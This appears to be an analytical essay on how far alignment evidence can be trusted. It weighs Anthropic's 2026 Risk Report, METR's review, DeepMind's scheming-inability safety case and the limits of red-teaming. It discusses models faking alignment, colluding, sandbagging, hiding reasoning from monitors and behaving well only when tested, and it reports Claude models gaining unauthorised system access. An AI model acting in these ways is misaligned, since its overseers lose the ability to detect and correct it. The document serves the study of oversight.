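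- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the answers of a weaker supervisor.
- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs and then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

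They then asked which of seven conditions might defeat each one. The table rearranges their answers.

| Condition | Techniques it might defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
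| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes emergent misalignment | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Models generalise dangerously from alignment training | All except Scientist AI | None |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the cheapest techniques to use, but they share nearly all their weaknesses because they rely on the same basic training process. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In Dung and Mai's table, dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode that might defeat both. Some of the table's entries are doubtful, though. It lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

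The table's main limitation is that it records only whether a condition could defeat a technique. Two techniques might both fail if capabilities grew enough, but at very different levels of capability, so a developer could see the first fail while the second still worked. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and nobody has measured how often these techniques fail together.

Their table also concerns techniques for aligning a model, not evidence that it is aligned, and they deliberately leave out safety evaluations. Some of the conditions would affect evidence too. A model that pretended to be aligned could undermine RLHF and also pass the tests of whether RLHF had worked. If AI systems colluded, an AI that graded or monitored another could give a false report. Developers therefore can't assume that a test will fail independently of the training it is meant to check.

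### The claims in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment in the company's models poses a low risk of catastrophic harm. The report covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. It considers eight ways a model might cause such harm, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models and copying itself to computers outside the company.

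The report divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is a kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear over a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent if it would appear in so few situations that testers might plausibly miss it. For each kind, the expected harm is

(chance that it occurs) × (harm if it occurs) × (share of the harm that nobody prevents)

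Anthropic then makes eight claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving evidence that Anthropic would detect. The right-hand column of the table assesses how far each claim depends on this first one.

| Claim | Dependence on claim 1 |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | |
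| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Partial: the known cases might be the visible part of something worse |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Strong: the argument is largely that nobody has seen any |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Strong, though it also relies on the models' limited abilities |
| 5. Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Strong: monitors have to notice the attempts |
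| 6. Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Strong, for the same reason |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Weak: it mainly concerns whether the list of eight is long enough |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Partial: a planted fault would also have to escape detection |

Anthropic acknowledges much of this. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes many of the other claims would fail if the first were false. Finding no misalignment is evidence that there is none only to the extent that misalignment would have been visible.

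Claim 5 shows how the dependence works. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause serious harm would probably need several attempts, that some would happen where monitors are watching, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. If monitors have a 30% chance of noticing each of ten attempts, and the chances are independent, they notice at least one with probability

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

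But a model that could hide one attempt could probably hide the others the same way, so the ten chances would be closer to a single chance.

The evidence for claim 1 comes mostly from tests in which the models were poor at several things a covert model would need, including reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning and disguising their actions. But a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them in these tests too, so the argument seems circular.

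Anthropic reasonably replies that such abilities probably develop gradually. A model with moderate covert capabilities would sometimes try to hide something and fail, and researchers would catch it before any model became good enough to hide everything. The tests could therefore have found evidence of misalignment, just as two kitchen scales could have disagreed. The reply fails if the abilities appear suddenly, a possibility Anthropic lists among its report's limitations.

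Training may also have made the models' written reasoning less reliable. According to thezvi, the report discloses that this reasoning had considerable exposure to grading during training. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks acceptable may learn to write acceptable reasoning even if something else determines its actions. That would weaken the evidence for claim 1 and any monitoring that relies on reading what models write.

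### Four arguments against pervasive misalignment

Anthropic supports claim 3 with four arguments, which look like a case of multiple determination.

| Argument | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| 3.1. Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests it is unlikely | Someone would have noticed it in those models, and the new ones resemble them |
| 3.2. Experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment suggests it is somewhat unlikely | Misalignment that arises naturally would be about as conspicuous |
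| 3.3. The training of the covered models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it | Warning signs would have appeared during training |
| 3.4. It is unlikely given the results of the alignment assessment | The models neither saw through the assessment nor learned merely to pass it |

The first, third and fourth arguments rely heavily on the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed misalignment. If the models could hide it, all three arguments could fail together. The second is the most independent, because researchers knew that the models they had made were misaligned and could see how conspicuous the result was. But experiments with hidden objectives suggest that misalignment planted on purpose may be easier to find than misalignment that arises naturally.

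Four independent arguments can be much stronger evidence than two. Suppose that, if a model were pervasively misaligned, each argument would still have a 20% chance of looking sound. If the arguments were independent, all four would look sound with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If the first, third and fourth always looked sound or unsound together, the probability would be 0.2², or 4%, which is 25 times as high. The real dependence is presumably only partial, since the third argument also draws on what Anthropic knows about its training methods, but the four arguments together are still closer in strength to two independent arguments than to four.

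On balance, thezvi accepts claim 3, because people would probably have noticed pervasive misalignment by now. He is less convinced by Anthropic's view that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessment, and argues that it would undermine the assessment much more if a model were dangerously misaligned. He is right to focus on that case. An aligned model behaves well whether or not it recognises a test, so recognition mainly affects how often a misaligned model would pass, and Anthropic can't estimate that by averaging over models that are mostly harmless.

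He also doubts that the assessment is independent of training, because people tend to manage whatever they know they will measure. Claude raised the same concern in its review of the Risk Report's argument, which the report includes. Claude's agreement with Anthropic would have been weak evidence, since its training resembles that of the models under assessment, but its criticism is harder to dismiss as bias in Anthropic's favour.

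Claim 7 has a different weakness, because it is in effect a claim about the catch-all hypothesis. Anthropic has to argue that the eight routes to harm it thought of cover most of the danger, even counting routes nobody has thought of. Ruling out all eight is evidence about a ninth only if the eight are a fair sample, and thezvi objects that they are not, since Anthropic chose them and then worked on defences against them. His example of what the list misses is a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026. He thinks most of the harm there was incidental, whereas Anthropic's threat model concerns intentional harm.

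Anthropic could reply that nobody can list unknown dangers, and that its rating makes some allowance for them. According to thezvi, the claims alone would make the covered risk "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because of uncertainty. SiliconANGLE reports that this rating was higher than the previous one, and that Anthropic attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

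### Why METR agreed

In October 2026 METR published an outside assessment of the same argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

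Anthropic and METR agreed on the conclusion for partly different reasons, but a mistake in the underlying tests could have misled both organisations. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They checked Anthropic's reasoning without collecting separate observations. Their agreement therefore strengthens the conclusion less than that of two witnesses who identify the same van from different features.

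Anthropic could also have vetoed the review. METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the publication process didn't change any of its conclusions, and a review this critical doesn't look like the product of pressure. The lack of independent data weakens METR's agreement as evidence more than the possibility of a veto does.

METR's main reason, the model's limited capabilities, also affects how long its conclusion is likely to last. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk, also partly because their capabilities were limited. Two favourable reviews a year apart don't necessarily amount to a growing record of safety, because developers are trying to make their models more capable, and each new model weakens the main reason for the verdict. The claim that a model can't yet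 do serious harm may be true and well supported, but it may not hold for later models. A claim about why a model behaves well would have a better chance of outlasting that model.

### DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

Google DeepMind tried to avoid the question of alignment altogether. In 2025 it published a safety case (a structured argument with supporting evidence) that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own objectives. According to the safety case, a model would need both stealth, at the level of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its surroundings, so showing that it lacked either would be enough. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked both.

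Six outside reviewers then spent about four person-months on the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that DeepMind's stealth tests were less independent than one might expect from their number, and that its situational awareness tests were narrow. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

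The reviewers decided against giving likelihood ratios because the pieces of evidence overlapped and any numbers would have been highly subjective. Multiplying the ratios as if the tests were independent would have made the evidence look far stronger than it was.

They also pointed out that DeepMind had not shown that Gemini was trying to do well on the tests. A model that deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging, could fail the tests of both stealth and situational awareness, so the same problem could undermine both halves of the argument. DeepMind has a fairly strong answer. To sandbag, a model would have to recognise the tests and see why a low score would help it, which already takes some of the situational awareness being tested. A model without that awareness might still score too low for other reasons, such as being given poor tools, but it would not be doing so deliberately.

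Barrett and colleagues also challenged the theory behind the tests. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both show that one mistake by someone with the right access can cause severe harm without stealth. They weaken the general claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. They do less to weaken a case about scheming, because both were accidents, and a model that wanted to cause such an event might still have to hide its intention.

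The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision. It served its purpose as research because DeepMind stated its assumptions clearly enough for others to challenge them.

### What a clean record can prove

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail. One success proves that the failure is possible, but finding no failures may only mean that the testers didn't try the right thing. A small test can miss even common failures. If Mythos 5's true rate of unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise was 9 in 43, a tester who ran it only ten times would have about a 10% chance of seeing none.

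Larger samples help with this problem. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So 10,000 trials without a failure suggest a rate below 0.03%, which would still allow up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use, which they are not if the model can recognise them as tests.

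The testers also have to notice the failures that occur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

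That is much better evidence than the first search provided. But finding all four known incidents is a small test of a search method, because a method that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude did the reviewing, so it might also have overlooked misconduct that Claude models tend to consider acceptable. A different developer's model, or people reading a random sample, would be less likely to overlook the same misconduct.

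A more general argument holds that no finite number of behavioural tests can establish that a model is aligned. For any list of tests, some possible model passes every one and behaves badly in a situation that isn't on the list. The small models trained on brackets are a real example of this problem, since two different rules fitted all their training data.

The usual reply is that this argument would apply to every general law, since no finite number of observations can establish one. Scientists still reasonably expect the next stone to fall, because they know a good deal about which alternatives are plausible and choose experiments that would distinguish between them. Alignment researchers can do the same, for instance by testing a model as an agent after it has passed tests in chats.

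But evaluation awareness limits this reply, because a model might plausibly behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it. No number of tests that the model recognises can distinguish this from real alignment. Monitoring ordinary use does help, because a model that misbehaves whenever it believes itself unobserved should do so quite often in ordinary use. Monitoring provides much weaker evidence about a model that would misbehave only when it had a rare chance to gain a great deal, since months of ordinary use might not include one.
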